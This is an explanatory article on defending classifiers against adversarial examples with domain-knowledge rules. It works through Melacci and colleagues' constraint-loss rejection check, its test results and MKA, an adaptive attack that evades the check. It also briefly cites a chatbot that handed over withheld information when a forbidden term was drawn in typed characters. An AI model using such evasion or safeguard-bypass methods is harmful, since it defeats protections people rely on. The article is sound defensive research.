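# Domain knowledge as a defence against adversarial attacks: what rules add, how they are evaded, and what is unsolved

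## What is a defence built on domain knowledge?

A defence built on domain knowledge protects a machine-learning system by using facts about its subject matter, such as "every cat is an animal", in addition to what the system learned from its training examples. A rule is a piece of domain knowledge stated precisely enough for a program to check, often as a logical formula.

Take a photograph of a motorbike. An attacker changes its pixels slightly, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) now reports "cat" but does not report "animal". Those two answers cannot both be right. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, use a toy problem of this kind, with four classes and four rules:

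- every cat is an animal;
- every motorbike is a vehicle;
- no vehicle is an animal;
- every input belongs to at least one of the four classes.

Nobody has the true label at hand once a system is in use, but a defender can detect the contradiction from the outputs alone, without the original photograph or any earlier experience of the attack. The contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. An attacker can also avoid it by switching on "animal" together with "cat" and switching off "motorbike" and "vehicle", since those answers break none of the four rules.

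### Attacks and attackers

The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks as evasion because they target a trained model. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, plants the backdoor during training and later sets it off with a chosen trigger. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that in malware detection, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

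Attacking a classifier is trivial if the attacker can change the input without limit, since anyone can make it report "cat" by giving it a picture of a cat. Most studies therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, and require the distance D(x, x′) between the original input x and the altered input x′ to be at most ε under a stated norm (a way of measuring the size of a change). Under the L∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε. The L2 norm measures the straight-line distance between the two images, so many small changes add up, and the L0 norm counts how many features have changed. This approach assumes that a small change does not change the input's true class. That is reasonable for photographs but much less so for software, because the author of a malicious program can add any amount to the file as long as it still does its damage.

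Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, a grey-box attacker has partial access, and a black-box attacker has none. Some black-box attackers can send inputs to the system and read the answers. Another black-box method is to train a substitute model on similar data, attack the substitute, and try the result on the real target.

Attackers facing a rule-based defence differ in whether they know the rules, as well as in how much access they have to the model. In *AuxBlocks* (2019), a black-box attacker knows neither the model nor the defence, a "static" attacker knows only the model, and an adaptive attacker knows both. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, and Melacci and colleagues define their white-box attacker as one who also knows the rules. But someone can run a standard attack with full access to a model's weights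 and ignore the rules, so a white-box test is not necessarily adaptive. The *AuxBlocks* scheme also omits attackers who know the rules but cannot see inside the model, a likely case when the rules are common knowledge, such as that cats are animals.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is final, using knowledge of that defence and respecting only the agreed limits, such as the budget. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test against an attacker unaware of the defence as only a sanity check. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a maxim of cryptography from 1883, under which a designer assumes that the enemy knows how the system works. A defender may still keep something secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, but the secret should be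 easy to replace after a leak, and attackers should not be able to extract it by querying the system. Rules based on facts about the world are hard to replace. A defender whose rules leak can check different ones, but the number of true and useful rules is limited.

The motorbike example depends on the type of classifier. A single-label classifier assigns each input to exactly one class, so the label "cat" has no other label to contradict. A multi-label classifier scores each class separately and may report several classes or none. This gives the attacker more options, since he can suppress one true label, suppress all of them, or add false ones, but each label he changes may clash with one he left alone. Designers can add a check for such clashes to a single-label system. Melacci and colleagues describe a classifier that shows users one answer from a set of mutually exclusive classes, while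 it computes further, hidden labels and checks the answer against them.

### Five kinds of domain knowledge

Rules about cats and vehicles restrict which labels may occur together. The cat rule is written ∀x: CAT(x) ⇒ ANIMAL(x), which means that every input that is a cat is also an animal. Such rules use only the labels that a multi-label classifier already produces, and Melacci and colleagues argue that experts can write them with less effort than it takes to label large batches of images. However, an if-then rule holds automatically whenever its "if" part is false, so an attacker who suppresses "cat" satisfies the cat rule whatever happens to "animal". The requirement that every input belong to some class partly closes this gap.

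Knowledge about an object's parts or visible properties lets a defence check a label against additional evidence in the image. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that a stop sign is an octagon. It proposes adding a separate octagon detector alongside the network that recognises stop signs. This detector may use different methods, such as older computer-vision techniques. If the network mistakes a rectangular speed-limit sign for a stop sign, the detector should find no octagon. An octagon is necessary for a stop sign, so its absence counts against that label, but it is not sufficient, because other things have eight sides. Sufficient or nearly sufficient evidence, such as the word "STOP" on a road sign, can restore a label that an attack has removed.

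In some fields the knowledge concerns the input itself and can be applied before any classifier runs. TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data across a network, but only TCP traffic carries the control markers known as TCP flags, so a record of UDP traffic with TCP flags describes something impossible. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) observes that a vigilant system could simply discard such a record. The paper contrasts this with research on images, which usually assumes that an attacker can change every pixel independently. Such rules therefore limit what an attacker can do and give the defender something to check.

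A designer can also build domain knowledge into the shape of the function that the classifier computes. In malware detection, for example, an attacker can easily add harmless-looking content to a malicious program, but without the source code it is hard to remove parts of the program without breaking it. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) seek a detector in which no transformation available to the attacker can change a "malicious" verdict to "benign". One way to build such a detector is to measure only features that the attacker can increase but not decrease, and to combine them in a monotone function, whose score never falls when a feature rises. The proportion of a given byte in a file is not a suitable feature, because an attacker can lower it by adding other bytes.

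That argument uses no perturbation budget. The attacker may add any amount of material, and the protection follows from the design as long as the assumption about the attacker's transformations holds. A proof that no permitted change can alter the prediction is called a certificate. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, apply the same principle to Android programs, and their argument covers a white-box attacker who has adapted to the design. They also identify the usual drawback of monotone detectors, which is that signs that a program is harmless cannot count in its favour because no feature may lower the score.

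Rules about permitted behaviour differ from other rules because they describe what someone wants, not how the world is. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) mentions safety rules in high-risk applications as specifications that a model's predictions must respect. A rule might forbid a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon, or forbid an agent (a model that takes actions, for example by typing commands into a computer) to delete files outside its own folder. When a prediction breaks a rule about the world, such as "a stop sign is an octagon", that is evidence that some prediction is mistaken. An agent can break the rule about deleting files even if all its beliefs about the files are correct, and the breach is itself the harm. Rules about behaviour are also harder to check when they concern meaning. NIST cites an attack in which a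 chatbot withheld harmful information when a forbidden term appeared in plain English, but supplied it when the attacker drew the same term as a picture made of typed characters.

### Where a rule acts

A rule can act during training, in the computation of the answer, or in a check that rejects suspect inputs.

During training it takes the form of a penalty. The designer chooses a constraint loss, written φ, a number that measures how strongly the model's outputs break the rules and is zero when they break none. Training then minimises

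label loss + λ · φ

where the label loss measures errors on the labelled examples and λ sets how much the rules count. The penalty can use unlabelled examples too, because nobody needs to know whether a picture shows a cat to see that "cat" without "animal" is wrong. But it only encourages consistency, and only around the training data. Nothing in the finished model forces the rule to hold elsewhere.

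*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) illustrates the difference between using a rule as a penalty and building it into the computation. In its example, a system uses video and seismic readings to decide whether to sound an alarm, and the rule is that the alarm should sound exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake. With the rule as a penalty, developers train three predictors, for burglary, earthquake and alarm, and penalise them when their outputs break the rule. With the rule as a definition, they train predictors only for burglary and earthquake, and the program derives the alarm from those. The second design is a neuro-symbolic model, in which neural networks recognise concepts (intermediate properties, here the burglary and the earthquake) and explicit rules derive the answer. The alarm then cannot contradict the concepts, but it can still be wrong, because an attacker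 who hides the burglar from the video predictor can keep the alarm silent even though the program applies the rule correctly.

Rules can also enter the computation less strictly. Gürel and colleagues learn a weight from data for the main network and each auxiliary detector, then choose the most probable answer given all their outputs, so the other components can override a rule. A monotone malware detector also builds knowledge into the computation, in the function that produces the score.

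A rejection check decides whether to accept the classifier's answer, without changing it. If the input looks suspect, the system declines to classify it. With a constraint loss, the system rejects an input when φ exceeds a threshold τ, which the designer sets on ordinary data so that few legitimate inputs are rejected. For rules about valid inputs, such as the one about TCP flags, the check can run before the classifier.

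The same rule can be used in several parts of a defence, and these uses can interfere with each other. Melacci and colleagues use the same rules in training and in the rejection check. They warn that the check works only if the model breaks the rules more often on inputs unlike the ordinary data than on the ordinary data itself. If the model followed the rules equally well everywhere, the check could not distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary inputs.

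### What it means for rules to help

The claim that rules help against attacks can mean that the system gives more correct answers under attack. Carlini and colleagues express the underlying quantity as the average, over ordinary inputs, of the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

where f is the model, y the true label and L the loss. Nobody can usually compute that maximum exactly, so researchers estimate it by running attacks. A weak attack makes the defence look better than it is.

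The claim can also mean that the system detects more attacks. Measuring detection requires both the share of attacked inputs that the system rejects and the share of clean inputs that it rejects, since a system that rejects every input misses no attacks. Rejecting an input also leaves the system without a correct answer. A moderation service can send a doubtful picture to a human reviewer, but a car approaching a junction must still decide how to respond to the sign.

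The claim can also be that an attacker who knows the defence will succeed but have to work harder. A common measure of this effort is the smallest change that fools the system, averaged over inputs. Where the size of a change means little, effort is measured in other ways. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) also counts the length of the series of edits that an attacker needs, and notes that a monotone classifier pushes attackers towards manipulations that take more effort and may destroy the malicious function they need to preserve.

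These measures can give different results for the same defence. Adding a rejection check to a finished classifier changes none of its labels, so it can raise detection without changing the number of correct answers. Or suppose an attacker needs a change of size 1.0 to fool a plain classifier on any input, and an informed attacker needs a change of size 1.5 once rules are added. A test that allows changes up to 1.2 shows complete protection and one that allows changes up to 2.0 shows none, although the rules increase the required change by 50% in both cases. The kinds of change the attacker can make matter just as much. An attacker who can only add content cannot evade a monotone malware detector. That guarantee doesn't hold if the attacker can also delete content, which *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* points out is often easy.

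## How do logical rules expose an attack that ignores them?

To get a motorbike classified as a cat, an attacker has to raise the score for "cat". If he does not know that the defender compares this score with the one for "animal", he has no reason to raise "animal" as well, and the mismatch can reveal the attack. Melacci and colleagues measure such mismatches with a constraint loss, φ, which their defence uses as a penalty in training and as the test for rejecting inputs.

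### Turning a rule into a penalty

The classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1. Melacci and colleagues read the score for "cat" as the degree to which "this is a cat" is true. Ordinary logic has only true and false, so they need versions of "and", "not" and "if … then" that also work for values in between. A t-norm is a function that extends "and" to degrees of truth. They use the product t-norm, which gives "a and b" the value a · b. "Not a" has the value 1 − a.

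The rule "v and z imply u" fails in only one situation, when v and z are true and u is false. The penalty for the rule is the degree to which the scores describe that situation:

v · z · (1 − u)

The penalty is 1 when v and z are 1 and u is 0. It is 0 if u is 1, or if either v or z is 0. The formula therefore agrees with ordinary logic when the scores are exactly 0 or 1, and it changes smoothly in between. Training needs this smoothness because it adjusts a network in small steps and has to compute which direction lowers the penalty. An "or" rule, such as "every input belongs to at least one class", fails only when all the classes are absent, so its penalty is the product of (1 − score) over all the classes.

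The constraint loss for an input x is the weighted sum of the penalties for all ℓ rules:

φ(x) = μ₁ · penalty₁(x) + μ₂ · penalty₂(x) + … + μ_ℓ · penalty_ℓ(x)

The weights μ let the designer count some rules more heavily than others. Melacci and colleagues average φ over the training images to get the training penalty. Complete labels would already reflect the rules, so the penalty gives the network new information only where labels are missing.

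A network can reduce a penalty in more than one way. If "cat" is at 0.9 and "animal" at 0.1, raising "animal" and lowering "cat" reduce the penalty, cat · (1 − animal), equally fast. The rule doesn't determine which change is right, so the network has to learn that from the labelled examples.

### The motorbike in numbers

Suppose an attacker alters the photograph of the motorbike, and the classifier now gives cat 0.9, animal 0.1, motorbike 0.1 and vehicle 0.9. With all weights equal to 1, the four rules give these penalties:

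- every cat is an animal: 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81;
- every motorbike is a vehicle: 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01;
- no vehicle is an animal: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09;
- at least one class applies: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081.

The total is about 0.918, and nearly all of it comes from the first rule. If the threshold τ were 0.5, the system would reject the photograph. The table compares this case with other sets of scores for the same four rules.

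| Case | cat | animal | motorbike | vehicle | φ | Result at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean motorbike | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.278 | accept |
| "Cat" raised, "motorbike" lowered | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.918 | reject |
| All classes suppressed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.846 | reject |
| Undecided classifier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.813 | reject |
| Consistent false cat | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.278 | accept |

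When the attacker suppresses every class, almost all of the loss comes from the rule that at least one class must apply. Without that rule, φ would be 0.19, lower than for the clean photograph. Melacci and colleagues therefore recommend larger weights for rules that push some class to be present. In their experiments, the rule that requires a main class has a weight of 10, and every other rule has a weight of 1.

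The undecided classifier's scores do not contradict each other outright, but their loss is almost as high as in the attacks. An unaltered but blurred photograph could produce such scores, so the check will also reject some legitimate inputs. The false cat prediction that satisfies the rules has the same loss as the clean motorbike, and an attacker who knows the rules can aim for it.

### Setting the threshold

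Melacci and colleagues choose τ so that the system rejects about 10% of validation images, which come from the same source as the training images but are not used to fit the network. Training images would give a misleading threshold because training has already lowered their φ.

On one dataset, Melacci and colleagues also raised and lowered τ by successive factors of ten. When τ was much too small, the system rejected many clean images, and when it was much too large, attacked images got through and the check added nothing. The value from the validation images was a reasonable compromise. A single threshold on the total is still crude, because one badly broken rule and many slightly broken ones can give the same φ. They suggest that a designer who knows which rules matter most could give each rule its own threshold, but they do not test this.

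The rule check takes little computation because it uses scores that the network has already produced, and the computation it adds grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules. Many other detectors instead compare each new input with stored training examples. Sotgiu (2023), a co-author of the method, notes in his thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that the number stored may come close to the size of the whole training set.

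### Why attacked images break rules, and when they do not

The training penalty does not prevent the scores from conflicting far from the training data, where ordinary neural networks often still give confident answers. An attacker's changes tend to move an image there.

The attacker also tries to control only some of the labels. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a general attack on multi-label classifiers, defines a targeted attack by a set of labels to change and a set to keep. Labels in neither set can take any value. According to *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024), attacks on chosen labels often change other labels by accident, and trying to keep all the others fixed makes the attack less effective, because changes to the input that serve one aim work against the other.

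Melacci and colleagues attack one image of an albatross this way. One of their rules is that a bird that is a good flier is an albatross, which is true of the seven species in that dataset. Suppose an attack pushes "albatross" down to 0.1 and "ostrich" up, but leaves "bird" and "good flier" at 0.9. The penalty for this rule alone is then 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.729. In the actual attack, φ rose step by step as the prediction changed from albatross to ostrich and ended above the threshold, although a person could hardly see the change to the picture.

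Detection depends on this difference between the data and their surroundings, and Melacci and colleagues define a measure of it. Let L be the training images and let H be a set of points spread evenly around the region where the data lie. They compute

ζ(H, L) = | φ(H) − φ(L) |

where φ(H) and φ(L) are the average constraint losses on the two sets. If ζ is close to zero, the classifier's outputs are "strongly paired", and the rejection check cannot work.

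Using the rules in both training and detection limits how strictly a designer should impose them. If the network were built so that no input could break the rules, φ would be zero for every input and the detector could not use it to identify attacks. A training penalty is less strict. It lowers φ on ordinary images, which allows a lower detection threshold, and it may lower φ less on other inputs, though this is hard to judge before the network is trained.

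Simple parent-child rules are especially easy to evade by raising the scores of a class and its group together. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images, has 100 classes in 20 groups, and almost all of its rules have the form "every trout is a fish" or "every fish is one of these five kinds". The remaining rules state that an image belongs to one class and one group. An attacker who makes the network classify a trout as a shark breaks none of these rules, because both are fish. Making it classify a trout as a rose should cause a conflict if the "fish" score stays high, but when Melacci and colleagues inspected successful attacks, they often found high scores for both a group and a matching class. This is probably because every training image of a rose is also an image of a flower, so the network learns to recognise both from the same visual features, and an attacker who imitates those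 features raises both scores.

The rules about animals link each species to several properties, which other species share in different combinations. The ostrich rule, for example, involves "bird", "fly", "long legs", "long neck" and "black". Changing the species should therefore affect several properties, and an attacker who ignores the rules is more likely to leave one that doesn't match the new species.

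### The black-box tests

Melacci and colleagues tested the defence on three image datasets:

- ANIMALS has 8,295 photographs of seven species, with 26 further classes for properties such as "hoofs" or "lays eggs". Most of its rules come from a benchmark by the computer scientist Patrick Winston.
- CIFAR-100 has 60,000 images with the 100 classes and 20 groups described above.
- PASCAL-Part has 10,102 images with 20 kinds of object and 44 kinds of part. Its rules list the parts of each object and the objects in which each part occurs.

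Only 30% of the training images had labels. The researchers also hid 90% of the labels on each labelled image in ANIMALS and 70% in PASCAL-Part. These conditions favour using rules in training, because the rules can fill in missing labels. With complete labels, this benefit would probably shrink, but the rejection check would still be available.

All the classifiers started from ResNet50, a widely used image network trained on a large general collection of images. In one version the researchers trained only a new final layer, and in the other they also fine-tuned the last convolutional layer, which extracts visual features. They trained each version with and without the rules.

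The attacker in these tests knew the target's architecture but had no access to its weights. He prepared his images on a surrogate, a network of the same design that he had trained on a different sample of the training data. At each of 50 steps, the attack lowered the score of the true main class and raised that of a wrong one, while keeping the L2 norm of the total change within a limit. The main classes are the seven species on ANIMALS, the 100 fine-grained classes on CIFAR-100 and the 20 objects on PASCAL-Part.

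This attacker did not know that a rule check existed, though on ANIMALS and CIFAR-100 he did know that the main classes exclude one another. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (2020), also assumes that the system shows users only its decisions on the main classes and hides the scores for properties such as "good flier".

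The next table gives the fine-tuned network's accuracy on the main classes, in per cent. The budgets are near the middle of the ranges the researchers tried. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half its range, or many values to change by much less.

| Fine-tuned network | ANIMALS, clean | ANIMALS, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.03 |
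|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 98.6 | 51.2 | 59.4 | 48.4 |
| Rules in training only | 99.1 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 51.6 |
| Rejection only | 92.7 | 88.9 | 57.4 | 55.1 |
| Rules in training and rejection | 93.2 | 98.3 | 56.7 | 60.2 |

On ANIMALS, training with the rules raises accuracy under attack from 51.2% to 76.7%, and adding the rejection check raises it to 98.3%. The 98.3% is higher than the 93.2% on clean images only because a rejected image counts as correct if it is attacked and as an error if it is clean. The 76.7% involves no rejection, so it is better evidence that the rules made the network itself harder to fool.

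The improvement on CIFAR-100 is much smaller. Rules in training add 3.2 percentage points under attack, and the check adds 8.6 more. This fits Melacci and colleagues' findings about pairing on that dataset. Clean images also break the rules more often on CIFAR-100, so the threshold has to be higher. For the fine-tuned network without rules in training, the average φ on clean test images was 0.96, compared with 0.38 on ANIMALS.

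For the networks with only a new final layer, which use of the rules helped more depended on the dataset. On ANIMALS, training with the rules raised accuracy under attack only from 45.3% to 47.7%, while using them only as a check raised it to 85.6%. On CIFAR-100, training with the rules helped more, raising accuracy under attack from 23.1% to 32.3%, compared with 27.6% for the check alone. Training with a larger λ forced the outputs to agree more closely with the rules. On CIFAR-100, this lowered accuracy on clean images from 52.9% to 50.5% but raised accuracy under attack from 32.3% to 35.5%.

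### What the check costs, and a detector without rules

Training with rules slightly improved the fine-tuned network's accuracy on clean images in both datasets, but the check that rejects images lowers it. On ANIMALS, clean accuracy falls by 5.9 points: of every hundred clean images, the system rejects about six that it would have classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, the loss is 2.0 points without rules in training and 3.3 points with them. The loss is probably smaller there because the network already misclassifies about 40% of clean images, and rejecting those does not lower its accuracy.

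The researchers also ran the same attack against Neural Rejection, a detector that uses no rules and rejects inputs that lie far from the training data in the network's internal representation. When added to the fine-tuned network without rules, Neural Rejection scored 91.0% under attack on ANIMALS and 58.0% on CIFAR-100, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The rule check, added to the same network, scored 88.9% and 55.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images. The rules outperformed Neural Rejection only when the researchers also used them in training. They did not combine Neural Rejection with a rule-trained network, so it is unclear whether that lead came from the check or the training.

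### Attacks that satisfy the rules by accident

An attacker who doesn't know the rules will not necessarily break them. Melacci and colleagues also transferred images from four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks on single-label classifiers. None of the four considers the rules. One of them, APGD-CE, improves the altered image step by step, adjusts its own step size and restarts several times.

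When the fine-tuned ANIMALS network used the rules in training and in the check, its accuracy was 82.2% under APGD-CE and 98.3% under the researchers' own attack. When only the final layer was new, the figures were 56.0% and 91.2%. The network confidently misclassified many of the altered images, yet its outputs still satisfied the rules. Melacci and colleagues explain that APGD-CE had pushed these images into regions where the outputs are paired. A stronger search for a wrong answer can therefore produce one that satisfies the rules, even if the attacker did not intend it.

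The other three attacks left accuracy at 99.9% on the fully defended fine-tuned network. This is weaker evidence for the rules because two of the attacks, FAB-T and Square, had done little damage to the undefended network, reducing its accuracy only to 95.7% and 98.2%. The check rejected FAB-T's images particularly easily. FAB-T looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into another class, and images close to a boundary tend to have undecided scores, which raise φ even without an outright contradiction, as in the row of 0.5s in the motorbike example.

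### The exception on PASCAL-Part

Several objects can appear in one PASCAL-Part image, so the researchers measured F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of reported classes that are right with the share of true classes that the network finds. Adding the rules to training raised the fine-tuned network's F1 on the 20 objects from 70.4% to 75.0% on clean images. Under attack, training with the rules and applying the check both helped somewhat. But the check worked better on networks trained without the rules, the opposite of the result in the table for ANIMALS and CIFAR-100.

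Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. Small parts such as a headlight or a paw are hard to recognise, and when the network detects parts that are not there, the rules spread those errors to other classes during training. The part scores are unreliable even on clean images. When the fine-tuned network was trained without rules, its average φ on clean test images was 2.45, more than two completely broken rules of ordinary weight would produce. Training with rules reduced it to 0.84, still more than double the 0.38 of the ANIMALS network trained without rules.

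The form of the rules may also limit what the check can detect. One rule requires a motorbike to show at least one of a wheel, a headlight, a handlebar or a saddle. If "motorbike" scores 0.9 and each of the four parts scores 0.5, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. With the same scores, a rule that required all four parts would give a penalty of 0.9 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 0.84. This stricter rule would expose far more attacks, but it would be false for every photograph where the rider's leg hides the saddle.

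### Missing and wrong rules

A defender will rarely have a complete and correct list of rules. Melacci and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing every rule that mentions "mammal", every rule that mentions "bird", or both groups. They retrained the fine-tuned ANIMALS network with each reduced list and attacked it at ε = 0.5, again through a surrogate. Accuracy under attack with the check rose as the list grew, and even the shortest list gave higher accuracy than no check.

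Only four of the 16 if-then rules for ANIMALS mention neither "mammal" nor "bird", and they concern the cheetah, tiger, giraffe and zebra. None of these four protects the albatross, ostrich or penguin. The requirement that exactly one species be present does not depend on those properties and carries ten times the usual weight, so it may account for much of the protection that remains.

The researchers then introduced errors in three ways:

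- They altered four existing rules. In one, feathers became a sign of a mammal, and in another, a white hoofed animal with black stripes became a tiger.
- They added four false rules, such as "everything that flies is a mammal".
- They loosened the conclusions of four rules, so that a white hoofed animal with black stripes could be "a zebra or a tiger".

All three kinds of error reduced the accuracy of the network that had learned from the rules, since some rules now contradicted the labelled examples or allowed mistakes. The check still improved accuracy substantially in every case, though slightly less than with correct rules. The check adds up the violations of all the rules, so the correct ones partly make up for the faulty ones. Adding false rules did more harm than altering existing ones, and loosening the conclusions did the most harm.

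The loosened rules were the worst, even though they are still true. Every zebra is "a zebra or a tiger", but an attacker who turns a zebra into a tiger no longer breaks that rule. The comparison is not quite even, because all four loosened rules had a species as their conclusion, while the altered and added rules were divided between species and properties. The damage may therefore have come partly from which rules the researchers changed, and not only from how they changed them.

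With faulty rules, the check also worked better on a network trained without them. A network that has learned a false rule tends to follow it on both clean and attacked images, so the check has less to detect. A defender who doubts some of the rules may therefore do better to use them only to reject inputs. These tests cover one dataset, one perturbation budget and four faulty rules at a time, and they do not show how many faulty rules it would take for the check to stop helping.

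## What happens when the attacker knows the rules?

An attacker who knows that the defender compares "cat" with "animal" can raise both scores. The constraint loss φ changes smoothly with the network's scores, so an attack can lower it in the same small steps that training uses. Melacci and colleagues build this into MKA, their multi-label knowledge-driven adversarial attack. Within the perturbation budget ε, MKA searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

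(score of the true class − score of a wrong class) + α · φ(x′)

The difference in brackets falls as the wrong class overtakes the true one, and φ falls as the outputs come closer to satisfying the rules. The weight α sets how much the rules count. Setting α to zero gives the attack used in the black-box tests, which does not take the rules into account. Once the wrong class leads by a set margin, MKA stops counting any further lead, so only a lower φ improves the total.

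The defender uses φ to find labels that don't fit together. The attacker uses it to find the labels he has to change together.

### Why all four outputs have to move

In the motorbike example, the four outputs consistently describe a cat, so they pass the check even though all four are wrong. The table shows what happens if the attacker changes only some of the outputs.

| Outputs the attacker has changed | cat | animal | motorbike | vehicle | φ |
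|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.278 |
| Cat, motorbike | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.918 |
| Cat, motorbike, animal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.911 |
| Cat, motorbike, vehicle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.983 |
| All four | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.278 |

Once the attacker has raised "cat" and lowered "motorbike", he gains almost nothing by raising "animal" as well. That satisfies the cat rule, but the picture now counts as both a vehicle and an animal, which breaks another rule. If he lowers "vehicle" instead, the cat rule is still broken because "animal" is still low. The loss drops only when he makes both changes.

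This makes the search harder than it looks from the formula. From the second row, a small rise in "animal" lowers one penalty by almost exactly as much as it raises another. The quickest way to reduce φ is to bring "cat" back down, which undoes the attack. A large α can therefore push the image back towards its true class, while a small one can leave φ above the threshold. Melacci and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the attacker the lowest total.

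The search can get past this barrier. When MKA changed the prediction for the earlier albatross image to ostrich, φ first rose as the prediction changed and then fell below the threshold. The defender would not see this rise, because the attacker runs the search on his own machine and submits only the finished image. The perturbation budget was ε = 1, twice that of the main tests, but a person could still hardly see the change to the image.

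### What the extra changes cost

Scores such as "rose" and "flower" tend to increase together, so changing four outputs may take less than twice as large an alteration as changing two. The alteration is likely to be larger under the more varied rules of ANIMALS.

Attackers can change many outputs at once. In *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tried to make a classifier report as many labels as possible. They tested nine attack methods against two classifiers on four image datasets with 20 to 81 categories. Methods that take repeated small steps did much better than single-step methods. The task became harder as the required number of labels grew, but a few methods could make the classifier report every label in the dataset under particular conditions.

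A prediction with every label switched on satisfies all rules of the form "every cat is an animal", so only rules that forbid a combination of labels can expose it. If all four scores in the motorbike example are 0.9, φ is 0.99, and 0.81 of that comes from the rule that no vehicle is an animal. Producing a false cat prediction that satisfies the rules is a different task, because the attacker has to raise some scores and lower others within the same budget.

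The next table shows accuracy on the main classes, in per cent, when attackers have full access to the model. MKA also uses the rules, while APGD-CE, the step-adjusting attack from AutoAttack, does not. The perturbation budgets are the same as in the black-box tests, ε = 0.5 on ANIMALS and ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-100, and a rejected attack again counts as a correct answer.

| Network | ANIMALS, MKA | ANIMALS, APGD-CE | CIFAR-100, MKA | CIFAR-100, APGD-CE |
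|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no rules | 25.6 | 21.9 | 29.0 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuned, rules in training only | 31.7 | 51.1 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuned, rejection only | 39.3 | 36.8 | 31.1 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuned, rules in training and rejection | 60.7 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 37.8 |
| New final layer only, rules in training and rejection | 56.8 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 35.0 |

On ANIMALS, the rules raise the fine-tuned network's accuracy under MKA from 25.6% to 60.7%, so they still help against an attacker who knows them. The same network scores 31.7% without the check, so nearly half of the 60.7% is probably images that the system refused to classify. In the network with only a new final layer, accuracy under MKA without the check was 25.0% whether or not it was trained with the rules.

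On CIFAR-100, with its simpler parent-child rules, the gain is only 8.6 percentage points, from 29.0% to 37.6%.

Melacci and colleagues state that MKA always evades detection if the budget is large enough. The defence therefore makes attacks harder but not impossible. On ANIMALS, an attacker needed larger changes to do the same damage to a network trained with the rules than to one trained without them. On CIFAR-100, this was true only at small budgets.

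Longer rule lists did not clearly make the informed attack harder. When Melacci and colleagues removed the rules about mammals, birds or both, accuracy under this attack changed a little but followed no clear trend, whereas longer lists had given better protection in the black-box test. An informed attacker works from the same list as the defender, so each rule added to the check is also added to the attack's objective.

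### How much of the damage comes from knowing the rules?

The fully defended ANIMALS network scored 98.3% in the black-box test and 60.7% under MKA with full access. The MKA attacker gained the model's weights as well as the rules, so the 37.6-point gap doesn't isolate the value of keeping the rules secret. Access to the weights alone makes attacks much more effective. The plain fine-tuned network, which uses no rules, fell from 51.2% to 25.6% between the same two tests. Under APGD-CE, which ignores the rules in both settings, the fully defended network's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 66.6% when the attacker could work on the real model instead of a surrogate.

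The two tests also used different attacks. In the black-box test, the researchers removed the limit on the wrong class's lead so that the attack would produce the most confident mistake it could. The white-box attack kept the limit, which made the rules easier to satisfy.

Running the MKA attack twice with full access, once with the rule term φ in its objective and once without, would show how much knowing the rules helps the attacker. Testing an attacker who knows the rules but has to work through a surrogate model would be just as informative. The results tables include neither test.

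An attack that ignored the rules sometimes did more damage than one that used them. Against the network with a new final layer, trained with the rules and protected by the check, APGD-CE ignored the rules and reduced accuracy to 47.8%, while MKA used them and reduced it only to 56.8%. Melacci and colleagues attribute this to APGD-CE's more advanced search method. Against the fully defended fine-tuned network, MKA was stronger, reducing accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 66.6% for APGD-CE.

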